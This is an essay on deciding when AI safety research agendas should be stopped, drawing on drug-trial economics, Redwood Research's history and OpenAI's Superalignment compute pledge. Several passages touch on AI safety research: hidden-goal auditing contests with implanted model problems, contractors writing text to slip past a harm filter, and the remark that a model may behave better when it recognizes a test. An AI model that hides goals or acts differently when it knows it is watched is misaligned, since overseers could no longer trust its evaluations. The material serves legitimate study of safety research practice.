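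An auditing contest would be a better test than another comparison of probes. One group would implant hidden problems in a set of models, and other groups would look for them without knowing what they were. Some groups would use SAEs or circuit tracing, others the Jacobian lens, and others only linear probes and conversations with the model. Each of these groups would get the same time and compute, including the compute to train its tools.

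Marks and his colleagues ran an earlier version of this contest, in which auditors had to find a model's hidden goal. Some auditors had the training data, and Marks later reported that an ordinary search of that data was a good alternative to SAEs. A new contest should therefore withhold the data. It should also include the cases Marks considers most valuable, where auditors know about an unwanted influence but have no examples that isolate it. To rule out a shared flaw, the organizers could require SAEs from several independent teams, trained on different models.

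Such a contest is feasible. If one set of tools finds 30 percent of the problems and another finds 60 percent, testing each set on about 42 models would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The organizers could start with Anthropic's 56 models with implanted behaviours, but implanted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, so they would also want some real cases that developers had kept secret.

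If SAEs from several teams regularly found problems that the other tools missed, Google DeepMind would have good reason to put people back on them. If SAEs did worse than the other tools even in these cases, a shared training flaw would be a much less convincing explanation, and Anthropic would have a strong reason to stop relying on similar features. If the Jacobian lens outperformed the other tools and SAEs did not, ambitious interpretability would deserve more people, but SAEs would not. If auditors who only talked to the models did as well as the other auditors, both companies should consider moving people out of interpretability.

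## Whether single-agenda organizations stop failing work in time

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers dropped most of their work on sparse autoencoders and kept their jobs. The leader of a group with only one agenda may have to close the group if the agenda fails, so she has a reason to continue even when the evidence is against it. It is hard to tell how often leaders in AI safety do this, because few agendas have clearly failed. Drug companies also have to choose whether to continue or stop, but they do so at fixed points in testing, and outsiders can count the results.

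### Cancer drugs with no replacement

A company tests a new drug on people in three phases. Phase I usually involves fewer than 30 patients and mainly checks safety. Phase II involves up to a few hundred patients and tests whether the drug works. Phase III may involve thousands. In one sample of large companies' trials, the average cost was $24 million for Phase II and $86 million for Phase III. After each phase, managers decide whether to pay for the next.

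*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) studied these decisions for 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Mature companies, which had drugs on the market and usually many more in development, sponsored 139 of them. Early-stage companies, which had no approved drug and often only one or two candidates, sponsored the other 96. The table divides the early-stage companies by whether they held more or less than $30 million in cash.

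| | Mature | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, entered Phase III within three more years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

Early-stage companies as a whole moved 61 percent of their candidates into Phase II, compared with 45 percent for mature companies, but tumours shrank in an average of 6 percent of patients in their Phase II trials, compared with 12 percent in mature companies' trials. The average was 4 percent for the early-stage companies with more cash.

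The gap in tumour response is less certain than the averages suggest. Among the 108 trials that began within two years of Phase I, it was 4.4 percentage points and not statistically significant. It rose to 5.9 points and became significant when Guedj and Scharfstein controlled for the type and stage of cancer and for patients' earlier treatments.

Guedj and Scharfstein argue that managers are reluctant to abandon their only viable drug. Shareholders should want a Phase II trial if

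pX − I ≥ A,

where p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is what success would be worth, I is the cost of the trial and A is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now. A manager who would lose her position, or the value of her specialized knowledge, gets a private benefit b from continuing. She therefore goes ahead if

pX − I + b ≥ A.

Suppose success is worth $200 million, the trial costs $20 million and an abandoned drug is worth nothing. Shareholders should want the trial if its chance of success is at least 10 percent. A manager who gets a private benefit worth $10 million from running the trial, whether or not it succeeds, will run it if the chance is at least 5 percent.

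Project managers in mature companies also want their own drugs to continue, but executives above them choose among many drugs and have no special reason to protect one. In an early-stage company, a shortage of cash can be a similar check on weak drugs, because the manager has to ask investors to pay for the trial, and they will refuse if they expect to lose money. A manager who already has the cash doesn't need to ask, which may be why the companies with more cash took so many weak drugs into Phase II.

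Guedj and Scharfstein note that b could also represent overoptimism. A manager who overrates her drug would make the same decisions as one who is protecting her job, so the data cannot distinguish them. The difference matters because a guarantee of other work might persuade a leader worried about her job to stop, but would do little to change the mind of an overconfident one.

### Other explanations for the weak results

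Guedj and Scharfstein found little evidence that higher earnings from successful drugs justified early-stage companies' long shots. Early-stage and mature companies had similarly novel drugs, judging by how many earlier cancer drugs worked in the same way, and controlling for novelty and market size hardly changed the results. Early-stage companies' drugs earned an average of $13 million in their first year on the market, compared with $100 million for mature companies' drugs. That comparison covers only 24 drugs, though, and mature companies probably had better sales teams.

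Mature companies may also have been better at running trials. An experienced team might get a better result from the same drug by choosing doses and patients well. Experience doesn't easily explain why early-stage companies with more cash did worse than those with less. But companies may raise the most money when investors are enthusiastic and not very selective, so some of the richest may have had weak drugs from the start.

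A lower standard for continuing may not explain all the results. If early-stage companies had started with equally good drugs and differed only in that standard, they would have advanced every drug that a mature company would have, plus some weaker ones, so at least as large a share of their original candidates should have reached Phase III. Only 8 percent of their candidates did so within the time limits, compared with 16 percent of mature companies' candidates. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven, so this is only a hint that early-stage companies also had worse drugs, ran worse trials or couldn't afford Phase III.

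The drugs' later status is more direct evidence about whether companies stopped projects. Mature companies had ended 43 percent of their projects or let them lapse without further reports, compared with 25 percent for early-stage companies. Early-stage companies still had 42 percent of their candidates in Phase II, about twice the share for mature companies. Some of those candidates may have been promising drugs waiting for money, but the pattern is what one would expect if managers put off the decision to stop.

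The study is weaker evidence about the effects of having a single project than its title suggests. Guedj and Scharfstein classified a company as early-stage if its revenue was below $30 million, regardless of how many projects it had. Early-stage companies were also younger, poorer and less experienced, and any of these differences could have affected their decisions.

### Separating low standards from weak drugs

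In *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (2009), Arora, Gambardella and colleagues measured scope directly and tried to separate the quality of a company's drugs from its standards for testing them. They followed 3,311 projects at 329 companies that began laboratory and animal testing in the United States between 1980 and 1994. They studied the decision whether to start human trials, which comes before the decisions in the cancer study.

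In their model, a company starts trials if the chance of success exceeds a threshold equal to the extra cost of the trials divided by the extra revenue from an approved drug. A low success rate in trials could mean that this threshold is low or that the company's drugs are poor.

To distinguish the two, Arora and colleagues used facts, such as the number of competitors, that should affect the minimum chance of success a company requires but not whether a drug works. A crowded market reduces what a drug would earn, so a company should require a better chance of success before testing it, but competitors don't make the drug less effective. Their method depends on this assumption.

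The estimated minimum was 13 percent for established drug companies, 11 percent for biotech companies founded before 1988, and 3 percent for younger ones. But the younger companies also had much worse drugs. They took only 30 percent of their projects into human trials, compared with 57 percent for established companies, even though their standard was lower. The paper gives two estimates of their success rate in trials, 7 and 4 percent, compared with 27 and 22 percent for established companies.

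This supports part of Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation but suggests that they may have attributed too much to reluctance. The estimate of the younger companies' lower standard is also imprecise. After Arora and colleagues allowed for scale and scope, the difference between younger and established companies' standards was not statistically significant.

Arora and colleagues measured scope with an index that is zero if all of a company's projects are for one disease and approaches one as they spread over many. Companies with broader scope required a higher chance of success before starting trials. The minimum was about 12 percent for a company with average scope. The model estimates that it would be about 5 percent for an otherwise identical company working on only one disease, with a margin of error from 2 to 11 percent. The effect of scope on drug quality was too uncertain to interpret.

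A broad company may set a higher standard for its next drug because it already has many drugs in trials, and another trial could strain its staff and budget. Its managers need not be more honest with themselves. Allowing for scale and scope changed the estimated difference between younger and established biotech companies very little, so most of that difference probably came from something else about young companies, such as their investors or their lack of routines for choosing projects.

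### Reluctance in companies with other projects

Managers who could move their staff to other work can also be slow to stop failing projects. In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2024) studied more than 10,000 trial projects that US companies started between 1985 and 2019. They measured delays against the expected completion date that companies file for each phase, and found that the average phase finished nearly a year late.

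Companies were less likely to stop delayed drug projects, even though a delay adds to the cost and so should, if anything, make a project less attractive. A typical increase in delay (one standard deviation) went with a 4-percentage-point fall in the chance of stopping, from a base of 31 percent. Delayed drugs were no better than others on several measures of quality. Companies were also less likely to stop projects when Guenzel and Liu could attribute the delay to crowded trial sites, which should be unrelated to the drug's quality.

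Guenzel and Liu report that a lack of alternative projects did not explain the effect. The effect was twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the phase. It was also stronger when more of the chief executive's wealth depended on the share price, perhaps because investors might see a cancelled project as bad news about the company. Companies with delayed projects also started fewer new ones.

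Guedj, in *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance*, found that 40 large drug companies were more likely to continue projects they ran under contract with a smaller company than projects of their own, although the contract projects were less likely to succeed. Guedj suggests that the contracts made it harder to adapt when circumstances changed. The companies with more varied work also tended to invest more in their weak divisions.

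An AI safety organization with five agendas could have as much trouble stopping failing work in time as one with a single agenda if each agenda's founder decides when it ends, or if a grant pays for only one kind of work. Displaced researchers could join another agenda, but someone still has to be willing and able to move them.

### Redwood Research

Redwood Research began in mid-2021, when Buck Shlegeris and several others dropped an earlier project to do experiments on AI safety. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, both leaders at Redwood, reviewed its early choices in unusual detail and described two agendas that they now think they handled badly. Greenblatt joined in December 2021, so he was judging some of his own work.

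Redwood's first agenda was adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a system fail and then train it on them. The system was a filter for a language model that continued fan fiction, and it had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors tried to write passages that would get past the filter, using a tool that showed which words the filter was reacting to and suggested replacements.

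About six people worked on the adversarial training project at first, and for six months it occupied all of Redwood's growing technical staff. In late 2021, the leaders decided that the project had gone pretty well and opened a second agenda, interpretability. Redwood therefore had a single agenda for only about half a year. Its leaders still considered the first agenda a success when they moved most of the staff off it, leaving four people to finish the project.

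The finished filter was only slightly harder to fool than one trained with simpler methods. Redwood's first account of the results overstated them, and after outsiders objected, its staff published an apology and a more cautious description. Shlegeris remembers feeling pressure to look strong and competent because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for new staff. This pressure resembles the concern about investors in Guenzel and Liu's study, since a young organization may worry that an honest report of weak results will drive away the people it needs.

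Shlegeris now thinks the project went "surprisingly badly". He wishes Redwood had assumed its first paper would be poor, started with a one-month project, and published something sooner. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, told him that the paper had not had much influence on Anthropic's later "constitutional classifiers", which block harmful requests and answers.

Those later classifiers make it less clear that Redwood was right to stop. They have a lot in common with Redwood's filter, although Redwood used an artificial definition of harm and wasn't thinking of models as assistants that answer questions. Greenblatt said Redwood should perhaps have built something similar in 2022 or 2023, and that it might have been a huge win. Redwood may have spent too long on one version of the idea and then given up on the broader idea too early.

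Redwood's leaders took up interpretability partly because Anthropic had shared promising unpublished work. Shlegeris also thought interpretability suited his mathematical strengths, and Paul Christiano, whom the leaders often consulted, considered the plan reasonable. Redwood's researchers produced several results, including a widely known account of how a small language model identifies which person a sentence refers to.

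In late 2022, about a year after the work began, two sets of findings made the leaders doubt it. One came from causal scrubbing, a method they had developed to score how well an explanation accounts for a model's behaviour. The scores were unimpressive for explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, including some the leaders had believed.

The other came from Greenblatt's study of how small models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this behaviour because it made up a fairly large part of what the models had to learn, whereas many researchers picked behaviours that looked easy to explain. He broke the models' calculations into the effects of single words, then of pairs and larger combinations. He found a great many small rules that adjusted one another, and no simple way to reproduce their combined effect except by training another model.

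Redwood's staff had built the tests that counted against their own agenda, which one wouldn't expect from managers protecting a project. Shlegeris also had a reason to defend the agenda, because he had chosen it partly to suit himself. But he and Greenblatt don't think the change came in time. Shlegeris said that Redwood should have skipped interpretability and thought harder about how AI would develop and what safety plan would follow. Greenblatt listed poor judgement about "when to give up on things" among their mistakes.

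Redwood now works on control, one of the agendas in Arb Research's survey. Shlegeris says its staff look for fairly easy measures that might otherwise not get done, especially at an AI company that is moving fast and taking risks. Greenblatt worries that Redwood has overcorrected. He thinks the field has too few new ambitious projects, and he still hopes somebody will learn to decode model reasoning that isn't in readable text.

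### MIRI

Before Redwood, Shlegeris worked at MIRI, an older organization. Describing the field around 2021, he said MIRI had "kind of given up on" its main technical research, which he had worked on. MIRI therefore lasted longer than the work, unlike a company that closes when its only drug fails.

Shlegeris didn't say how long MIRI's leaders took to reach that point or what persuaded them, so his remark is evidence that they stopped but not that they stopped in time. Judging when to stop may be especially hard for a group like MIRI. Krakovna noted in 2017 that no other group was exploring the same assumptions, so MIRI's leaders would have had little to compare a slow year with.

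### Whether these cases contradict the drug evidence

The drug studies compare rates, so two examples of organizations that gave up an agenda do not contradict them. Early-stage companies held back 37 of their 96 cancer drugs from Phase II for at least two years, which means that even managers with few alternatives often declined to go ahead quickly. If safety organizations behaved the same way, it would still be easy to find two that had given up an agenda.

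Redwood's leaders probably had less to lose by dropping their agenda than the leaders of a company with one drug would (a smaller b, in Guedj and Scharfstein's terms). Redwood's researchers could use their machine learning skills on the next agenda, and the organization could keep its general aim of reducing the risk from AI. ARC's or LawZero's leaders might lose more, because their staff have trained for one unusual approach and their funders gave money with that approach in mind.

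When a drug trial ends, however, managers have the results and must decide whether to pay for an expensive next phase. Redwood had no such decision point until its researchers invented a way to score explanations, and a less curious group might not have invented one. The lack of fixed decision points could make safety organizations slower than drug companies to stop failing work, even if their leaders have less to lose.

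A large grant that funds a group for five years can let it continue a failing agenda without convincing anyone new, as the early-stage companies with more cash could. Secure funding seemed to help the biologists in Azoulay and colleagues' study, but they also faced a demanding review after several years. A long grant may therefore be safer with a serious outside review.

The cases are also a biased sample, because outsiders are more likely to hear about organizations that stopped in time. An organization that gives up an agenda usually has to explain itself to staff and funders, and sometimes publishes the explanation. One that continues with a failing agenda keeps publishing progress reports, which makes the failure harder to recognize. Suppose 20 organizations have failing agendas and only five stop in time. If outsiders learn about four of those five but recognize failure at only 10 percent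 of the other 15, about 73 percent of the organizations they know about will have stopped in time, although the true figure is 25 percent.

### What data would settle the question

Funders have the most useful records, because they receive reports from groups that never announce a failure. For each new grant, they could ask the group to write down the assumption its agenda depends on, a result that would count against it, and the date by which that result should be available. The group would report every few months how many people work on each agenda. Researchers could measure the time from the first bad result to a large cut in that agenda's staff, and compare single-agenda with multi-agenda organizations.

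Researchers would also need to check whether stopping was right, because a study that counted only late stops would favor leaders who stop too early. Independent judges could read the evidence available on the agreed date, with the organization's name removed, and say whether they would continue the work. Later work by other groups could also reveal some cases where an organization stopped too early, as Anthropic's classifiers may have done for Redwood.

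A simple comparison of stopping rates would again need more cases than the field has. Researchers would need about 150 agendas of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the cancer study.

Researchers might learn more from fewer cases by studying accidental delays. Some groups get their computers months late for reasons unrelated to their research. If those groups then stick with disappointing agendas longer than groups whose computers arrived on time, the delay itself is probably making them reluctant to stop. Researchers could also compare agendas still controlled by their founders with those that have passed to new leads. If new leads in single-agenda groups stop as readily as those in larger organizations, the founder's attachment matters more than the lack of another agenda.

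## What pharmaceutical and corporate R&D can teach

Most drug projects fail, so drug companies have had to find ways to limit the cost of each failure, though they may still stop some projects too late. Companies that develop other new products face a similar problem. Their main methods are funding projects in stages, adjusting each project's value for its chance of success, scoring projects against a list of criteria, and reserving part of the budget for exploratory work.

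### Paying for one stage at a time

Suppose a first test of a new product costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.2. Full development costs 10 and then succeeds with probability 0.5, and a finished product pays 60. A company that commits itself to both stages in advance spends 11 for a 10 percent chance of 60, and loses 5 on average. If it pays for development only after the test succeeds, its average result is

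−1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 60 − 10) = 3.

The company is better off by 8 on average because it avoids spending 10 in the 80 percent of cases where the test fails, even though the product is no better than before.

The gain disappears if managers ignore the test. Suppose they develop a fraction f of the products that fail it, and none of those products works. The average result is then 3 − 8f, so the company loses money once managers develop more than three in eight of them. The early-stage companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's study may have had this problem with their cancer drugs.

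The test also has to be informative. In the example, passing it raises a product's chance of success from 10 percent to 50 percent. If a pass raised it only to 20 percent, the company would lose 0.6 on average and would do better to drop the product without testing it. A pass has to raise the chance above 25 percent to justify the cost of the test.

The director with twelve researchers could treat a three-month pilot by two people as the test, and a year's work by eight people as full development. She would want the pilot to test the assumption most likely to be false rather than the part most likely to make a good demonstration. Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment was a test of this kind, but the team ran it after building and releasing a large collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so it had already done much of the full-development work.

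### Adjusting value for risk

Companies extend the same arithmetic to projects with many stages. The *probability-adjusted value* of a project is

V = p₁p₂…pₙR − (C₁ + p₁C₂ + p₁p₂C₃ + …),

where R is what the finished product would earn, p₁ is the chance of passing the first stage, C₁ is what that stage costs, and so on. Each cost counts only in proportion to the chance that the project gets that far. Companies also discount costs and earnings that are years away.

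Drug companies can estimate the probabilities from past projects. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) cites an analysis of 9,704 development projects from 2011 to 2020. The success rates were 52 percent in Phase I, 29 percent in Phase II, 58 percent in Phase III and 91 percent at the final regulatory review, or 8 percent overall. Before costs, a drug that would be worth $1 billion if approved is therefore worth about $80 million when it enters Phase I. If it passes each trial, the company learns more about the same molecule, and its value rises to about $153 million at the start of Phase II and $528 million at the start of Phase III.

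The calculation requires a forecast of earnings, which may be little more than a guess for an early project. Companies can use a scoring system instead. *Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery* proposes one for drugs that act on a large family of cell receptors. Assessors score a project 0, 1 or 2 on each of five axes, then convert the scores to a total out of 100, with each axis weighted between 15 and 25 percent. A project generally advances if it scores 75 or more, advances conditionally if it scores 60 to 74, and stops for rework if it scores below 60.

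The system also has "hard-stop" rules: a zero on certain axes stops a project whatever its total. Without them, a project could score zero on an axis worth 25 percent, get full marks on the other four and still advance with 75. Similarly, a safety method that a capable model can easily evade could advance by scoring well on everything else.

### What went with better results

Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt (2001), in *Portfolio management for new product development*, compared these methods in a large survey of North American firms. Financial methods were the most popular but gave the worst results overall on six measures of performance. The top firms relied more on scoring and on strategic methods, in which leaders start from the kinds of work the business needs. In a companion paper, Cooper and colleagues add that the best businesses tended to use several methods together.

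Financial methods may do badly because they make uncertain forecasts look exact, so managers trust them too much. But the survey cannot show that the choice of method caused the results. A firm might adopt strict financial rules because it already had weak products and little cash, and a firm that uses several methods may have better managers. The survey is also 25 years old, and two of its authors, Cooper and Edgett, have a commercial interest in the subject. They promote their approach in *Portfolio Management*, an overview on the website of a company that sells it.

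*Portfolio Management in New Product Development*, by Cooper and colleagues, describes a strategic method in which leaders divide the budget into "buckets" before looking at individual projects. They might reserve 70 percent for improving existing products, 20 percent for new ones and 10 percent for exploratory research. Projects then compete only with others in the same bucket, so an exploratory project doesn't have to look as safe as a small improvement to an existing product. Leaders still have to choose the shares, without a formula for deciding whether exploratory research should get 10 percent or 20.

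### AstraZeneca's reform

The drug company AstraZeneca changed its methods after a series of failures. It reviewed its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and published the results in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014). According to Krol's *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (2014), the company had let unusually many drugs through Phase I and then had disproportionately many failures in Phase II. In 40 percent of the projects that ended because the drug didn't work, the team said it had lacked clear data linking the drug's target to the disease, or a well-validated animal model.

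AstraZeneca used to judge its teams by how many compounds they had in active testing, which gave them a reason to advance any drug that met the minimum standard. The teams also developed back-up molecules in case a leading drug failed, but many were only slight variations on that drug. One project had seven back-ups, and all seven failed because of the same toxicology finding, so they protected the project from that risk no better than a single back-up would have.

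Many other companies have rewarded managers in a similar way. Da Rin and colleagues found that the share of biopharmaceutical companies in their sample that tied managers' pay to research goals rose from 14 percent in 2000 to 69 percent in 2020. A common goal was the number of projects that moved to the next phase. Relative to drugs licensed from other companies, drugs developed in-house did worse in Phase II at companies with such pay than at companies without it. Da Rin and colleagues argue that managers know more than their employers about a drug's prospects at that point, and are rarely blamed for a Phase II failure. But companies often introduced this kind of pay because their research was already becoming less productive, which makes the effect of the pay harder to isolate.

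AstraZeneca's reform began in 2011 and asked teams to get five things right, the "5Rs":

- the right target: changing it should affect the disease.
- the right tissue: enough of the drug should reach the relevant part of the body.
- the right safety: the team should understand the likely harms early.
- the right patient: trials should include the people most likely to benefit.
- the right commercial potential: the drug should be worth developing if it works.

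The company also tried to build a culture in which teams looked for the truth about a drug instead of defending it. Teams had to state how the drug was supposed to affect the disease, and managers encouraged them to look for biological markers that would show whether the drug was working.

Senchaudhuri's *Maximizing Preclinical Knowledge for Optimal R&D* gives figures on how AstraZeneca's portfolio changed, and also promotes decision software that her company first developed with AstraZeneca's scientists. The first three rows of the table use her figures, and the last is the company's own headline result.

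| | 2005–2010 | 2012–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| New discovery programmes | 287 | 76 |
| Back-ups as a share of the portfolio | 28% | under 7% |
| Large automated screens of compounds per year | 45 | 20 |
| Success rate from choosing a candidate drug to completing Phase III | 4% | 19% |

Senchaudhuri adds that early decisions came to depend on a drug's scientific rather than commercial potential, because nobody could forecast sales accurately at that stage. Krol reported that Phase I success rates had fallen since the reform while Phase II rates had risen. A company that funds in stages should want this pattern, since it means weak drugs fail before the company has spent much on them.

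The rise from 4 to 19 percent is large, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show what caused it. *Six decades of evidence*, part of a dispute about animal testing, points out that AstraZeneca changed its targets, modelling, choice of patients and safety assessment together, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one change. Other companies also had access to better genetic data and markers in the later period. A company that reforms after unusually poor years will often do better even if the reform does nothing.

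Another difficulty is that AstraZeneca had probably chosen many of the drugs that completed Phase III in 2012–2016 before it changed its rules, given the estimate, cited by Da Rin and colleagues, of more than 13 years from discovery to approval. The reform could have improved how the company tested those drugs, but not how it chose them.

AstraZeneca may also have raised its success rate partly by avoiding difficult projects. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) noted that the company's data covered well-established targets, and that novel biology would be a better test. Suppose a company has two projects with a 30 percent chance of success and eight with a 5 percent chance. Dropping the eight raises its average success rate from 10 to 30 percent, but its expected number of successes falls from 1 to 0.6. The money it saves might produce more than 0.4 successes elsewhere, but the success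 rate alone doesn't show whether it does.

### The projects that a strict score removes

Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, studied what companies lose by avoiding novel projects. They scored the novelty of 17,630 small-molecule drug candidates by comparing each one's structure with those of earlier drugs that had entered human trials. Scores range from 0, for a molecule identical to an earlier one, to 1, for a molecule with nothing in common with any of them. They then looked for *successors*, which are very similar drugs whose development began after the original had entered human trials.

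Among drugs that entered trials at the same time for the same disease, a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty was associated with 29 percent more successors and 32 percent more revenue from those successors. Failed drugs had successors too. In the late 1970s, for example, the Japanese company Sankyo developed compactin, which lowered cholesterol in animals, but the company later abandoned the drug because of adverse effects. Merck developed a similar compound, lovastatin, which became the first approved statin in 1987.

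Successors of unapproved drugs earned over $16 billion a year in total, compared with about $10 billion for successors of approved drugs. Approved drugs each led to far more revenue on average, but there were many more unapproved drugs. Some of the unapproved drugs were still in development, so not all of them had failed.

Despite these benefits, companies were about 15 percent less likely to start human trials of a drug for each standard deviation increase in novelty. The novel drugs that reached the market earned more than the others. Frankel and colleagues conclude that companies required higher expected earnings before developing novel drugs.

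They explain this with a trade-off between evaluation and learning. An incremental drug is easier to evaluate, because earlier work on similar molecules helps a company screen out likely failures. A novel drug is harder to evaluate but makes later drugs like it easier to judge. In a simplified form of their model, a company should develop a novel drug if

direct profit + αβμΔ > 0.

Here μ is the expected number of later related drugs, Δ is the value that better screening adds to each one, α is the share of them the company will get to develop itself, and β is how much it values later profits compared with present ones.

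The staged example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose nobody has invented the cheap first test yet. Developing the product costs 10 for a 10 percent chance of earning 60, an expected loss of 4. But whether the product succeeds or fails, researchers learn how to build the test, which they can then use on three similar products. Each of those is worth 3 with the test and isn't worth developing without it. Including all three turns the expected loss of 4 into an expected gain of 5. If rivals will develop two of the three, the company expects a loss of 1 and probably won't go ahead.

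A rule that scores each project only on its own prospects would reject this one in either case. If every company used that rule, nobody would invent the test, and the other three products would never go ahead either. The five-axis scoring system could have a similar effect. A project with the middle mark on every axis scores 50, which is too low to continue. A new idea will rarely get better marks because nobody has collected the evidence for it yet.

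About half of the revenue from successors went to rivals of the company that developed the original drug. As the model predicts, companies developed less novel drugs in fields with more competitors. They developed more novel ones where they could expect more successors.

These are correlations, and novel drugs may differ in ways unrelated to information. For example, they might naturally produce more failures and more great successes. Frankel and colleagues cannot rule this out because nobody records every idea a company considers. But their main results were similar when they left out drugs that resembled an approved predecessor, which makes it less likely that companies preferred incremental drugs only because they were copying earlier successes.

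### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A cancer trial can count the patients whose tumours shrink, and the drug company can agree with regulators in advance on how to define success. Safety researchers have no agreed endpoint. They want to know whether a method will still work on systems more capable than any they can test today. Even when a test gives a clear score, they may disagree about what it measured, as Marks and Nanda did over the harmful-intent experiment. A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test, which a drug cannot do. So passing an early test will often raise an agenda's chance of success by less than a good Phase II result does for a drug.

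Safety research also has no sales figure to use for R. A director could use the expected reduction in the risk of catastrophe, as Christiano did for ARC, but informed people can easily differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of it. Suppose they put an agenda's chance of success between 5 and 20 percent, and its benefit between 10 and 100 units. Its probability-adjusted value could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 20. If one agenda scores 4.1 and another scores 3.8, the director has learned almost nothing about which is better.

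Few safety agendas have finished, so past success rates are not much help either. If 29 percent of 1,000 past drug projects passed a stage, a standard calculation puts the underlying rate between about 26 and 32 percent. If two of 12 finished safety agendas had succeeded, the range would be roughly 2 to 48 percent, and people would also have to agree on which two had succeeded. There is no reason to think the drug industry's more precise figure of 8 percent applies to safety agendas.

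Safety research largely benefits people other than those who do it, so safety organizations may have reason to explore more than drug companies do. Cooper and Sommer note in *Value-Based Strategy-Reward-Win Portfolio Management for New Products* that standard financial measures capture value to the shareholder, and they want companies to count environmental effects as well. A non-profit that wants to reduce the risk from AI has even less reason to ignore what other groups gain from its work. In Frankel and colleagues' model, it should set α close to 1, which makes the project that invents the cheap test worth doing. A funder that judges the non-profit only by the non-profit's own results would push it to explore less, as drug companies do.

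Other groups can learn from a failed project only if they hear about it. Drug companies disclose much of their research in patents, articles and mandatory filings, so Merck could learn from Sankyo's drug. No equivalent rule requires a safety organization to report an agenda that didn't work. Google DeepMind chose to publish its negative results on sparse autoencoders, but an organization that quietly moves its staff to other work keeps most of what it learned from the failure to itself.

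### What a safety organization could use

Staged funding is the easiest of these methods for an AI safety organization to adopt, because it doesn't require a sales forecast or a long record of past projects. The director needs a test that takes fairly little staff time and compute, a written statement of which results would stop the work, and the willingness to stop it if those results appear. She should spend less on weaker tests.

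Reserved shares also work without exact estimates. With twelve researchers, the smallest useful reserve might be two or three people. The director could use it for projects with poor prospects of their own that would teach other groups something even if they failed. She should ask what specifically those groups would learn and who would use it, since almost any failing project can be called informative.

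A scoring system is more useful for its questions than for its totals. A few disqualifying criteria, such as having no way to tell whether a method has worked, could keep the director from funding a project with an obvious gap. Ranking five agendas by their total weighted scores and funding them in that order would mostly reward the agenda with the most generous assessors.

Probability-adjusted value is misleading as a ranking, but the director can use the same calculation to find the minimum chance of success that would justify going ahead. In the staged example, development after a successful test costs 10 and could earn 60, so it is worth funding if the chance of success is above one in six. If her advisers' estimates range from 30 to 70 percent, she can go ahead without deciding who is right, but if some fall below one in six, as in a range of 5 to 40 percent, the disagreement affects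 the decision and she may need another test.

She should be careful about using success rates to judge project leads. A lead whose reputation depends on how many pilots become full projects has the same incentive as AstraZeneca's old teams. She would do better to reward leads for pilots that gave a clear answer, including those that led her to stop the work.

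## How safety teams inside AI companies gain and lose compute and staff

Funding projects in stages requires control of the staff and compute for the next stage, which the head of safety research at an AI company may not have. She can usually decide how her researchers divide their time, but executives decide how many researchers and how much compute she gets, and they can change those amounts every few months.

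Executives' decisions also affect which agendas a safety team's leader can pursue. If an agenda needs hundreds of chips for months and executives refuse them, it stops, however promising she thinks it is. Other organizations may be unable to take it over. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, it argued that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute.

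### How a request for compute competes

Suppose the safety lead asks for 1,000 chips for six weeks. The head of products wants the same chips to serve customers, and can estimate the revenue. The head of training wants them to finish the next model two weeks sooner. The safety lead can only say that her experiment might show that an oversight method fails on larger models. Even an executive who cares about safety may postpone the experiment because a month's delay seems to do little harm, then postpone it again a month later for the same reason.

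OpenAI's leaders reassessed compute budgets every quarter, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects. A year-long project under such a system goes through four budget decisions. If it has an independent 80 percent chance of keeping its compute at each decision, it has a 41 percent chance of keeping it all year.

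Promising a share over several years doesn't necessarily help, because the promise may not specify how many machines the team can use this month. Suppose a company has 100 machines and promises safety researchers 20 percent of them over four years. It could mean at least three things:

| Meaning of the promise | Machines in years 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Machine-years used after ten months | Machine-years used after four years |
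|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the machines every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 16.7 | 80 |
| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.2 | 20 |
| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 0.8 | 20 |

A team that received one machine in the first year could complain under the first two meanings, but under the third it would have to wait until the fourth year to find out whether the company kept its promise.

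A share of today's machines also becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. If the company triples its machines every year, 20 machines go from a fifth of the total in the first year to less than 1 percent in the fourth.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, who later moved to Anthropic. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the effort over that period.

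The team's first aim was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. To make such a system trustworthy, researchers would work on scalable oversight, automated searches for bad behaviour, and automated interpretability. They would also train misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect the misalignment. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and kept it separate from work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

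In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. The pledge didn't cover compute it bought later. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that other teams' work on the problem counted, although Kahn and others have described the pledge as a promise to the Superalignment team.

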